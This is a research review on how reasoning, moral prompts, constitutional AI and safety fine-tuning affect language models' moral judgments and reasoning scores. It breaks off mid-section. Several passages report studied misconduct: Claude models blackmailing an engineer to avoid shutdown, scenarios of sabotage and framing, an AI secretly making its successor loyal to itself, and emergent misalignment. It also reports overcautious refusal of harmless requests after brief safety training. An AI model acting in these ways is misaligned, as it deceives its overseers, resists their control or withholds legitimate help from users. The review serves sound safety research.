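*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) separates the effect of reasoning from differences between models by switching reasoning on and off in each of five models. Each model judged 100 moral scenarios three times in each mode, and the majority answer counted. Reasoning reversed 1% of the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% of GPT-5.5's, 8% of DeepSeek-V3.1's and 9% of Qwen3.5's. The models also had to name the ethical theory behind each verdict, and reasoning changed that label more often, in 9% to 19% of the scenarios.

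Some of the differences between models may come from how much reasoning they did. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer, while Qwen used 2,639. Reasoning length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini used 532 tokens and was just as stable as Claude.

Madur also looked at the 21 scenarios on which the models had disagreed without thinking. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, the average number in agreement rose from 5.4 to 6.7 once the models could think. This result is weak because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran, and because agreement tends to rise by chance alone when the scenarios with the most disagreement are measured again. Agreement over all the scenarios hardly changed.

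The consistency of the verdicts provides better evidence that reasoning can improve moral answers. Madur wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, changing only a detail such as a person's race, religion or occupation. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten scenarios without thinking and on only one with thinking. With thinking, three of the five models became more consistent and none became less so. Ten scenarios are very few, but measuring consistency doesn't require anyone to decide which verdict is correct.

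Whether a model reasons before or after deciding also affects the kind of reasons it gives. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave many models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. A second model sorted their reasons into consequentialist ones, such as saving more lives, and deontological ones, which appeal to duties and rules such as treating everyone equally. The models gave mostly deontological reasons when they reasoned before deciding, and mostly consequentialist reasons when they decided first and explained afterwards.

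It is therefore risky to treat a model's moral explanation as a record of how it reached its verdict. This also makes the effects of moral prompts harder to interpret, because such a prompt might fill the chain of thought with talk of care and duty without changing the process that produces the answer.

### Values in a coding agent's instructions

None of these studies tests whether a moral instruction improves answers to non-moral problems. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) come closer in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*. They gave a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs by itself, a short statement of values and measured how good its programs were. They report finding no earlier controlled experiment of this kind in the literature they surveyed.

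The agent used Claude Opus 5 and worked on six tasks, including the sliding-number game 2048 and a geometry problem about packing circles into a square. In each run, it had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes to improve a program. It kept only its saved code and notes between sessions, and it reread the same values at the start of each session. Liang and colleagues ran each task ten times with each set of values and scored the final programs on data the agent had not seen.

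The values came from Schwartz's theory, which groups ten basic values into four broad types. Openness to change covers independence and novelty, and its opposite, conservation, covers security, conformity and tradition. Self-enhancement covers achievement and power. Self-transcendence covers concern for the welfare of others and for justice, and is the closest of the four to what people ordinarily call morality.

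One control told the agent in a single sentence that it had no values. The other, a placebo, gave the agent text on an unrelated subject, similar in length and structure to the moral instructions. The placebo matters because a longer instruction could affect the agent regardless of its content.

The table shows the results for all six tasks together. The effect size is the chance that a run with the given text outscores a run with no values, minus the chance of the reverse. It ranges from −1 to +1.

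| Text in the instructions | Effect on final score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | +0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | 0.653 |
| Placebo | −0.06 | 0.355 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | 0.043 |
| Conservation | −0.27 | 0.003 |

If we ignore ties, an effect of +0.38 means that a run with openness beats a run without values 69% of the time. A run with self-transcendence does so 42% of the time. On this evidence, the self-transcendence values, which are the most recognisably moral, did not help and may have done some harm.

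The harm from self-transcendence is uncertain. With five comparisons, a cautious reader would want a p-value below 0.01, and the p-value for self-transcendence is well above that. Its effects also varied widely by task. It improved circle packing (+0.56) but worsened play at 2048 (−0.88). The placebo also worsened play at 2048 (−0.50), so some of that loss may have come from irrelevant text in the instructions. Comparing self-transcendence directly with the placebo would help to settle this, but the main comparisons all use the agent without values as the baseline.

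We can learn little about morality from the success of openness, because its instruction to "prefer the bold transformation" over a safe small change is advice about searching for a better program and could appear in a programming manual. The values also had unusual power in this experiment, because the agent had to choose whichever change would most advance them. An agent that follows such an instruction might pass over the change that would raise its score the most. This is the kind of loss described in the theoretical argument for an alignment tax, although we can't tell from the programs' scores alone whether it happened.

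Liang and colleagues also tested a set of values distilled from the AI literature and found no detectable gain over using no values. The tasks were open-ended programming, so the results may not carry over to benchmarks such as AIME or GPQA Diamond. But they are some evidence against the claim that putting good values in a prompt generally improves a capable model's work.

Personas provide some indirect evidence. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, usually someone with a certain occupation or expertise. Liang and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. Kong and others found that role-play helped on some reasoning tasks, while Zheng and others found that personas in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) did not improve average accuracy on factual questions. The "detective" phrase that Kojima and colleagues tried also did worse than the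 plain one.

These results don't rule out that a moral persona helps, but they give little reason to expect it. A persona can also combine morality with competence. If the score rises when a prompt describes an honest and careful mathematician, the whole improvement may come from the words "careful mathematician".

### From better reasoning to moral behaviour

Some of the best-known work on reasoning and morality uses reasoning to help models follow safety rules, which is the reverse of this report's question. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, a reasoning model answers requests with OpenAI's written safety rules in its prompt, and a second model selects the answers that follow the rules best. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the selected chains of thought and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules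 without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a judge model that is given the rules.

OpenAI tested the method by measuring whether its models resisted attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers and whether they still answered harmless requests that looked dangerous. Both tests measure safe behaviour, so success shows only that a model can use its reasoning to apply safety rules. To find out whether the rules improved the model's reasoning, OpenAI would have needed mathematics or science scores and a matched control, such as a model trained on a guide to punctuation.

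*MoReBench* (2025) instead grades the moral reasoning itself. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria. A criterion might require the model to notice an affected person, weigh two conflicting duties or avoid recommending something illegal. A judge model checks which criteria a chain of thought meets.

Across 14 models, the chains of thought met an average of 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 47.9% of those for logical process, which concern how well a model integrates conflicting considerations. (The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%, but the individual models' scores support the higher ones.) *MoReBench*, a summary by Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) for the data company Scale AI, illustrates the gap with an AI chess tutor whose pupils rely on it too much. If the tutor helps less, the pupils may do worse in an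 important tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the damage to their learning but didn't take it into account in its answer. GPT-5 mini recognised the conflict and suggested adapting the amount of help. Neither recommended anything harmful, so a test of harmlessness alone would not have shown the difference.

This is evidence against one simple form of the claim that morality improves reasoning. Developers have trained these models to avoid harm fairly reliably, but they often reason poorly about dilemmas that involve possible harm.

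Handoko and colleagues also compared the models' scores with their results on four other tests: AIME 2025 (mathematics), LiveCodeBench (coding), Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many fields) and Chatbot Arena (users' preferences). The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. They call these correlations negligible and conclude that moral reasoning is a distinct ability.

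That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. With only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true value from about −0.36 to 0.67. The scores also depend on how much of its reasoning a model shows. A longer chain of thought has more chances to meet a criterion, and in three model families the smallest model scored best. For closed models such as Gemini, the judge usually saw only a summary of the reasoning. Correcting for length reversed the ranking by model size in some families, but it can't restore steps that a summary left out.

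Samway and colleagues also found no correlation, using different measurements. Models with higher scores on MMLU, the test of school and university subjects, were neither more nor less consequentialist overall. But they distinguished more sharply between cases, giving more weight to consequences when one group was larger and to duties when the groups were equal. This might reflect better moral reasoning, or only a more consistent habit.

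The weak correlation in MoReBench doesn't refute the claim that morality improves reasoning, because the 14 models differ in size, data and training methods, and the comparison did not add moral content to any of them or remove it. A strong correlation would not have shown the claim to be true either, since a larger model with better training might do well on both measures because of its size and training.

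## Training on principles, critiques and texts about values

Developers can also train a model on moral principles, by having it rewrite and rank its own answers, as in constitutional AI, or by adding texts about good conduct to its training data. Models trained in these ways usually behave better on safety tests. Fewer studies have checked the effect on general ability, and the main ones found no clear gain.

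### How constitutional AI works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgements about harm with a short list of written principles, the constitution. They started from a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it would also help with harmful requests. One of their examples illustrates the first stage:

1. A user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack.
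2. An instruction based on one of the principles asks the model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another instruction asks for a version without the harmful content. The revised answer advises strongly against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. Anthropic pairs the original request with the revised answer and fine-tunes a pretrained model on many such pairs.

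The second stage turns the principles into a reward:

5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful request. For the wifi question, one might simply refuse while the other also explains the objection.
6. A feedback model receives both answers and a principle, such as preferring what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. It estimates the probability that each answer is the better one, perhaps 30% and 70%.
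7. A preference model learns from these estimates to score any answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for the critiques and 16 for the comparisons, and picked one at random each time. They used about 183,000 harmful requests, most of them written by a model, and repeated the critique and revision four times for each. People still judged which answers were more helpful, and the preference model learned from their judgements as well as from the comparisons based on the principles. Training for helpfulness therefore shaped the final model's behaviour, as did the principles.

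### What the ratings measured

Crowdworkers tested the result by talking to two models at once and choosing the answer they preferred to each message. Bai and colleagues converted more than 18,000 of these choices into Elo scores, which are used in chess to rate players by whom they beat. The workers rated the constitutional models significantly more harmless than models trained on human judgements of harm, and not much less helpful.

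A separate test measured how well models could pick the better of two answers, using 438 pairs that Anthropic's researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. About half the pairs were chosen to be difficult. Larger models picked the better answer significantly more often when they first wrote a chain of thought, and averaging over five chains helped a little more. But the chains also made the feedback model overconfident, because it had usually settled on one answer by the end of each chain. Bai and colleagues had to limit its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, since models trained on its feedback gave more extreme responses without the limit.

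The labelling test shows that reasoning can improve judgements about harm, but it does not show that moral training improves reasoning. The final model was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful when trained with chain-of-thought labels.

The paper's main results include no mathematics or logic benchmark, and the helpfulness ratings can't replace one. Each worker wrote their own side of the conversation, so there was no answer key. A worker may prefer an answer because it is friendlier, more detailed or less evasive, and a model could improve in all these ways without solving any more mathematics problems.

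The ratings also depend on what the workers are told to value, whereas a reasoning score should not. In an earlier study, Anthropic asked workers to choose the more harmless answer. This time it told them to prefer a thoughtful explanation to an evasive refusal when both were equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness between two kinds of conventionally trained model was much smaller than before, and Bai and colleagues suspect the new instruction was the reason.

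### Two later tests of general ability

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured ability in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. From the rules with the broadest support, they built a "public" constitution with as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own "standard" constitution. They then trained one model on each, using the same pretraining data, human feedback, number of training steps and random seeds, so only the constitutions differed.

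On MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, the public model scored 72.3% and the standard model 72.4%. On GSM8K, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so the 0.4-point difference is about five problems, which is well within chance.

This is a good matched comparison of two sets of values. Only about half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, and the public one put much more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and it explained why the moon landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. If a commitment to objectivity improved reasoning in general, we might expect at least a small gain in mathematics, but none appeared.

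However, both models had a constitution, so the experiment can't show how either would have done without one. Huang and colleagues also tested Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial Anthropic model, which scored 73.2% on MMLU and 86.4% on GSM8K. It can't serve as a comparison without a constitution, because Anthropic trained its commercial models with the standard constitution too, and Claude Instant 1.2 also had added product features. Any effect of a constitution on these scores was also likely to be limited, because the principles only guided the choice between answers to harmful requests, and few of those requests involve arithmetic.

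The other test, *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025), repeated the method on a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Zhang first taught it to follow instructions, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 of its own revised answers. GPT-4o chose between pairs of new answers to produce 5,000 training examples. Zhang replaced the preference model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

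The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%. But the average score on MT-Bench, a test in which a judge model grades conversations out of ten, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. The drop was much larger on follow-up questions (5.28 to 4.28) than on opening questions (6.84 to 6.63). Zhang reported no separate mathematics score.

A fault in the training data is a more likely cause of the lower MT-Bench score than an alignment tax. Many of the revised answers contained strings of repeated emojis, and the finished model had learned to repeat itself, ending some answers by wishing the user a great day over and over. Such an ending becomes part of the input for the next question, which might explain why follow-up answers suffered most. Zhang partly blames an alignment tax, suggesting that the model lost points by declining toxic questions, but that explanation seems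 weak because MT-Bench consists of ordinary requests.

If this is right, the loss had little to do with moral content. A model trained on recipes with the same repeated emojis might have done just as badly. Zhang also concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but a test of one small model can't establish that, especially when cleaner data might have prevented the problem.

### Adding texts about values to pretraining

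Constitutional AI changes a model that has already learned most of what it knows. Some researchers have tried to introduce values earlier, while the model is still learning from ordinary text.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had another model rewrite many of them with an explanation of the harm. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains racism. The researchers also turned harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and gives its reasons. They then rewrote those dialogues as articles for a "Moral Education" dataset, so that the training data would include the same lessons outside conversations.

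The success rate of attempts to obtain harmful output fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. The drop can't be attributed to the moral articles alone, because the training also used other measures, including tags on harmful passages and a text-generation method that steers away from them. Maini and colleagues report no loss on standard language benchmarks, although the model refused too many harmless requests. They don't claim a gain, even though billions of tokens of their training text explained why things are wrong.

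*Alignment Pretraining* provides more detail on ability. Its models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. For some of them, about 1% of the text was extra documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The documents describe an AI that makes the right choice and explain why it rejected the alternative.

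The researchers then presented the models with similar scenarios and two possible actions. The model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without the extra documents and 9% of the time with them. The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on textbook scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, so the model had evidently learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

The next table shows the models' percentage scores on other tests after identical fine-tuning and preference training. ARC Easy consists of school science questions, and PIQA of questions about everyday physical tasks. The average also includes three tests not shown.

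| Documents about well-behaved AI | GSM8K | ARC Easy | PIQA | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 85 | 66 | 53 | 49 |
| Throughout training | 30 | 74 | 55 | 51 | 45 |
| In the last tenth or so of training | 37 | 83 | 58 | 47 | 47 |
| In a short extra stage at the end | 36 | 83 | 63 | 47 | 47 |

Average scores fell by two to four points. The mathematics results are inconclusive, since adding the documents throughout training lowered GSM8K scores by five points, while adding them late raised scores by one or two. PIQA scores fell for all three models. The paper describes MMLU scores as largely consistent, but two of the three models lost six points.

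The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs. They also suggest that adding almost any text, whether or not it is about values, might make the training data less suitable, because other researchers had carefully tuned the original web text so that models trained on it would do well on several of these benchmarks.

*Alignment Pretraining* came close to testing that explanation. The researchers also trained a model on the same quantity of similar documents in which the AI chooses the misaligned action. These documents are nearly a matched control for moral content, because both sets discuss the same dilemmas at similar length. If both models lost four points, the topic or format would be the cause, but if only the model trained on good conduct did, the values would be a more plausible cause. However, the paper's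 main comparison of abilities leaves out the model trained on misaligned conduct.

### Teaching the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of training makes good behaviour carry over to new situations. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried several training sets on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three similar scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

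| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists them and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | – | 19% |

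Training the model on examples of the right action had little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the action worked far better. In the advice data, people faced the temptation rather than the AI. This data worked as well as the largest dataset, with less than 1/28 of the text. The model trained on it also did best overall in a broader automated check of behaviour.

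Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's specification of how Claude should think and behave. Claude wrote these documents as blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers, and the researchers combined them with stories about admirable AI characters. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement from this kind of training lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, so the result doesn't show how such values interact with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

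These results are the best support in this section for the idea that a model can learn principles and not just rules. However, the main evaluations cover misbehaviour and knowledge of the constitution, and include no general reasoning benchmark.

The advice data could plausibly have improved some kinds of reasoning, though. In one example, the security architect of a power grid wants to let software respond to attacks with less human approval. The reply asks what caused an earlier outage, questions whether the approval rule is really the bottleneck, and proposes different levels of automation depending on how easily an action can be reversed. Much of this is good engineering advice, so if a model trained on such replies became better at planning, the benefit might come from the engineering rather than the ethics.

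### Does moral criticism teach criticism in general?

Constitutional AI is a poor example of how training on principles could improve reasoning by teaching a model to examine its own answers. Checking does help with mathematics, so a model that learned this habit might also get better at finding mistakes in a proof.

In the original method, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the revised answers but not on the critiques, so it learned to give answers like the revised ones without practising criticism itself. When they skipped the critiques and asked for revisions directly, small models' revisions were more harmful, but there was no noticeable difference for large models.

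Many of the critiques were also wrong. In one case, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. After the first revision, the model wrote that its new answer was perfect. Two rounds later, it wrote that the discussion of the law might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. The revisions still became more harmless. A poor critique can make an answer safer because almost any critique will push the model towards caution, but correcting a proof usually requires finding the actual mistake.

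The principles used in this method also don't have to be moral. Bai and colleagues expected it could also change a model's tone or writing style, and *Open Character Training* (2025) uses it to shape an assistant's persona. A constitution about clear prose would involve just as much rewriting and ranking as one about harm. If both raised a mathematics score by the same amount, the gain should be attributed to the procedure rather than to the moral content of the principles.

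The evidence on how far moral training generalises is mixed. The advice data in *Teaching Claude Why* changed how the model acted in quite different situations. In *Alignment Pretraining*, good behaviour extended to new dilemmas about AI, but the training documents had little effect on broad personality traits. They also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly unsafe examples starts to misbehave in general. Moral training doesn't always carry over to the rest of a model's conduct, so we need direct evidence before assuming that it carries over to mathematical reasoning.

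Training on technical criticism, by contrast, improves models' performance in mathematics. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models to critique flawed or unreliable solutions to problems, using critiques by GPT-4o as examples. These models beat models trained to imitate solutions by 4 to 10% across six mathematics benchmarks. One matched a model trained by reinforcement learning with 140 times as much computation.

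The gain held for three different base models, and it didn't depend much on where the flawed solutions came from or which model wrote the critiques. None of the training involved a moral principle, so the experiment doesn't show whether moral critiques help with mathematics. It does show that training on critiques can improve mathematics without any moral content. If a model improved at mathematics after practising moral criticism, the practice in criticism would therefore be the first explanation to suspect, and critiques of flawed mathematical solutions would probably have helped more.

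## Safety fine-tuning after reasoning training

The largest measured losses in reasoning ability occur in models that received safety training after reasoning training. Developers have good reason to use this order, because reasoning training can undo refusals that a model had already learned. The order also makes the effect of safety training simple to test, since researchers can measure the same model's reasoning just before and just after it.

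### The Safety Tax experiment

In the Georgia Tech study *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, making five passes through the set. They used two versions of the data. DirectRefusal had the same short piece of thinking before each refusal, while the other version, a sample from the SafeChain dataset, contained long reasoning about each request.

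The researchers then tested each model on three reasoning benchmarks and asked it 1,000 new harmful questions. A moderation model judged whether the answers were harmful. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| Reasoning model (s1.1-32B) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
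| After training on short refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| After training on reasoned refusals | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Training on the short refusals, which took ten minutes on eight GPUs, almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also cut average accuracy by about half, to less than the model had scored before reasoning training. Training on the reasoned refusals lowered average accuracy by only 7.09 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

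Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models built from the same chat model, using only GPQA to measure reasoning. DeepSeek32B's score fell from 55.56% to 40.40% with the short refusals and to 54.55% with the reasoned ones. LIMO32B's score fell from 49.49% to 34.85% with the short refusals and to 41.41% with the reasoned ones.

They conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety when developers train for them in this order. The result for LIMO32B doesn't fit that description, because the model lost accuracy without becoming safer. Training on the reasoned refusals lowered its GPQA score by 8 points, and its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

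The experiment also lacks a matched control. To test whether the safety content caused the damage, the researchers could have trained another copy of the model on 1,000 harmless questions, each with the same kind of short thought and a one-line answer. There is some reason to expect that this copy would have got worse too, because Li and colleagues trained a model on solutions without thinking steps, unrelated to safety, and it got worse at mathematics.

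### The disagreement over SafeChain

*SafeChain* (2025), which introduced the dataset, concluded that training on it makes a model safer while preserving its reasoning. Huang and colleagues say the paper even reported gains on some benchmarks, but their own results contradict those gains.

Both sets of results could be right, because the two teams trained different models. *SafeChain* used two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning in the SafeChain dataset came from a larger model of the same family. When Huang and colleagues trained DeepSeek32B, another model in that family, on this dataset, it lost only 1.01 points on GPQA, or two questions out of 198. The models from other families lost 7 and 8 points. Huang and colleagues suspected that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would have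 written itself.

They also used only 1,000 of the dataset's roughly 40,000 examples, all of them plain harmful requests. A sample like this teaches the model only when to refuse, so it may do more harm than a broader mixture.

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen3 reasoning models on SafeChain and, separately, on the data from *STAR-1* (2025). The STAR-1 data is a filtered set of about 1,000 examples whose reasoning refers to written safety policies. The table shows, in per cent, each model's average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and programming, and its average rate of unsafe answers on five safety tests.

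| Model | Safety data | Reasoning accuracy | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 81.3 | 41.7 |
| | SafeChain | 76.0 | 42.3 |
| | STAR-1 | 79.6 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 83.6 | 36.3 |
| | SafeChain | 78.0 | 39.5 |
| | STAR-1 | 79.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 85.8 | 39.8 |
| | SafeChain | 77.2 | 38.8 |
| | STAR-1 | 77.0 | 14.9 |

SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by 5 to 9 points and made almost no difference to safety. STAR-1 made the models much safer, and on the two smaller models it cost less than SafeChain did. If losing accuracy were simply the price of becoming safer, the dataset that improved safety more should have cost more. (The SafeChain figure for the largest model is less certain, because two of the four scores behind it are identical to another method's and may be a copying error.)

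Given these results, *SafeChain*'s conclusion is hard to accept as a general rule, but it may still hold for the DeepSeek models it is based on.

### The same refusals in the model's own words

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tested whether safety fine-tuning damages reasoning because the training text is unfamiliar to the model. Distribution shift is the gap between the text a model would write and the text it is trained on. If a training example contains words the model would rarely choose, training has to change the parameters a lot to make those words likely. Those parameters also produce the model's mathematics, so the change can affect that too.

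The researchers used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the Safety Tax experiment. They asked it to restate each piece of safety reasoning in its own words, and then each final answer. If a restatement was too long or turned into a commentary on the task, they kept the original text. They then trained one copy of the model on the original data and another on the restated data, with identical settings.

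*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports that the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks before any safety training. The table shows the averages after training. R1-ACT is a dataset whose reasoning always follows three steps: understand the request, assess the harm, and decide how to respond.

| Safety data | Original wording | Restated | Share of the loss avoided |
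|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |

The restated data worked almost as well as the original data for safety. On three safety tests, the model's average rate of safe answers was 38.3% before training and between 96% and 99% after training on any of the restated sets. A larger model, s1.1-32B, followed the same pattern with DirectRefusal, as its average on a slightly different set of benchmarks fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the restated data.

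This is the best evidence in the dispute because the restated data taught the model to refuse the same requests for much the same reasons. With DirectRefusal, the writing style accounts for about 30 of the 39 lost points, so the moral content can't have caused that part of the loss.

It is less clear which aspect of the writing matters. DirectRefusal repeats one short thought a thousand times, and restating it presumably made the examples more varied and perhaps longer, as well as more familiar to the model. The STAR-1 data doesn't rely on a single fixed thought, and restating it helped much less. This suggests that repetition caused some of the damage.

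Short refusals might also teach a model to think less about everything, including mathematics. That would explain why DirectRefusal did so much more harm than SafeChain in the first experiment, but confirming it would require the length of the models' solutions as well as the published accuracy scores. However, the paper on restating also cites a study in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability. The harm from a fixed short thought may therefore come from its being fixed rather than its length.

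As a second line of evidence, the researchers compared each trained model's answers to MATH-500 problems with the original model's, and found that accuracy fell as the answers became less similar. With 600 training examples, raising the share of restated examples from none to all increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. The changes in accuracy are informative, but some of the link with similarity is to be expected, because a model that can no longer solve a problem will write an answer unlike the one it wrote when it could.

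### The remaining nine points

Even with the restated refusals, the model scored 48.7, which is 9.1 points below its score of 57.8 before safety training. The safety content itself might have caused the drop. But the model had been told to act as a safety assistant and paraphrase someone else's reasoning, so the restated text was not exactly what it would have written unprompted, and this could also have contributed. Further training on any subject might also have lowered the score by a few points. Training a copy of the model on restated answers to harmless questions would help to separate these explanations.

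One result suggests that the strength of the training matters. The researchers repeated the experiment with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment smaller. With the restated data, the model gave safe answers 98.7% of the time and averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above the original 57.8%, so the remaining loss disappeared on these figures.

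The comparison run makes this result harder to trust. When the researchers used QLoRA with the original wording, all three safety scores and two of the four reasoning scores were identical to those before training. Either that training had almost no effect or someone copied the wrong figures into the table. It would be surprising if training had no effect on safety with the original wording but made it nearly perfect with a paraphrase.

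The full training was probably far more extensive than necessary. Just ten examples from DirectRefusal, R1-ACT or STAR-1 raised the average rate of safe answers to between 88% and 98%. The researchers concluded that the training only activated the model's existing knowledge of what was harmful.

However, after training on ten examples, the models refused between 48% and 70% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which superficially resemble harmful ones. The original model had refused none. Some of the improvement in safety therefore came from indiscriminate refusal, which requires no moral understanding.

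### Forgetting without any safety training

Neural networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a way to predict how much a model will forget. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task.

KL divergence measures how different two sets of probabilities are. It is zero if training leaves the probability of every output unchanged, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. Suppose the original model is equally likely to begin an answer with "Sorry" or "No", and the trained model begins with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "No" 10%. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

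The first experiment used a small network that could recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It was then trained to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. Supervised fine-tuning trained the network on one arbitrary choice of correct labels. Reinforcement learning let it keep whichever correct labels it was already most likely to give, and it forgot less about clothing. The divergence between the network's outputs before and after this training accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

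When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with the correct labels closest to what the network was already likely to output, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning was not harmful in itself. Refusals are similar because many wordings are acceptable. Training a model on one prescribed wording is like imposing an arbitrary label, while having it restate the refusal brings the training text closer to what it was already likely to write.

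They also trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop in the benchmark scores. With reinforcement learning, those scores hardly changed. The divergence accounted for 71% of the variation, a weaker relationship than in the small network but still useful.

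None of this training concerned safety, so these results don't directly explain the safety tax, but they show that training on mathematics can damage unrelated abilities in much the same way. We would expect supervised training on unfamiliar text to cause a large loss of ability whatever the subject, including safety.

The training method in the Safety Tax experiment also limits how far its results apply to commercial models. The experiment's simplified procedure used supervised fine-tuning, whereas DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for the corresponding stage of R1 and said that this stage also refined the model's reasoning.

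### A geometric account

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, uses geometry to describe when safety training should cost ability. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction makes the model safer and that moving it in another makes it more capable. Safety training can move the point only a limited distance. The account uses four quantities:

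- ΔS is the change in safety, or how far the point moves in the safety direction.
- ΔC is the change in ability, or how far it moves in the ability direction. A positive value is a gain and a negative value is a tax.
- B is the greatest distance that training may move the point.
- α is the angle between the safety direction and the ability direction.

For any given change in ability, the largest possible gain in safety is

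ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

The point can move at most a distance B, so the safety gain is largest when it moves that full distance straight in the safety direction, giving ΔS = B. The part of this movement along the ability direction is the change in ability, ΔC = B cos α. Substituting this into the formula gives the same safety gain, ΔS = B cos²α + B sin²α = B.

The table shows this calculation for three angles. Its last column gives B sin α, the largest safety gain possible with no change in ability.

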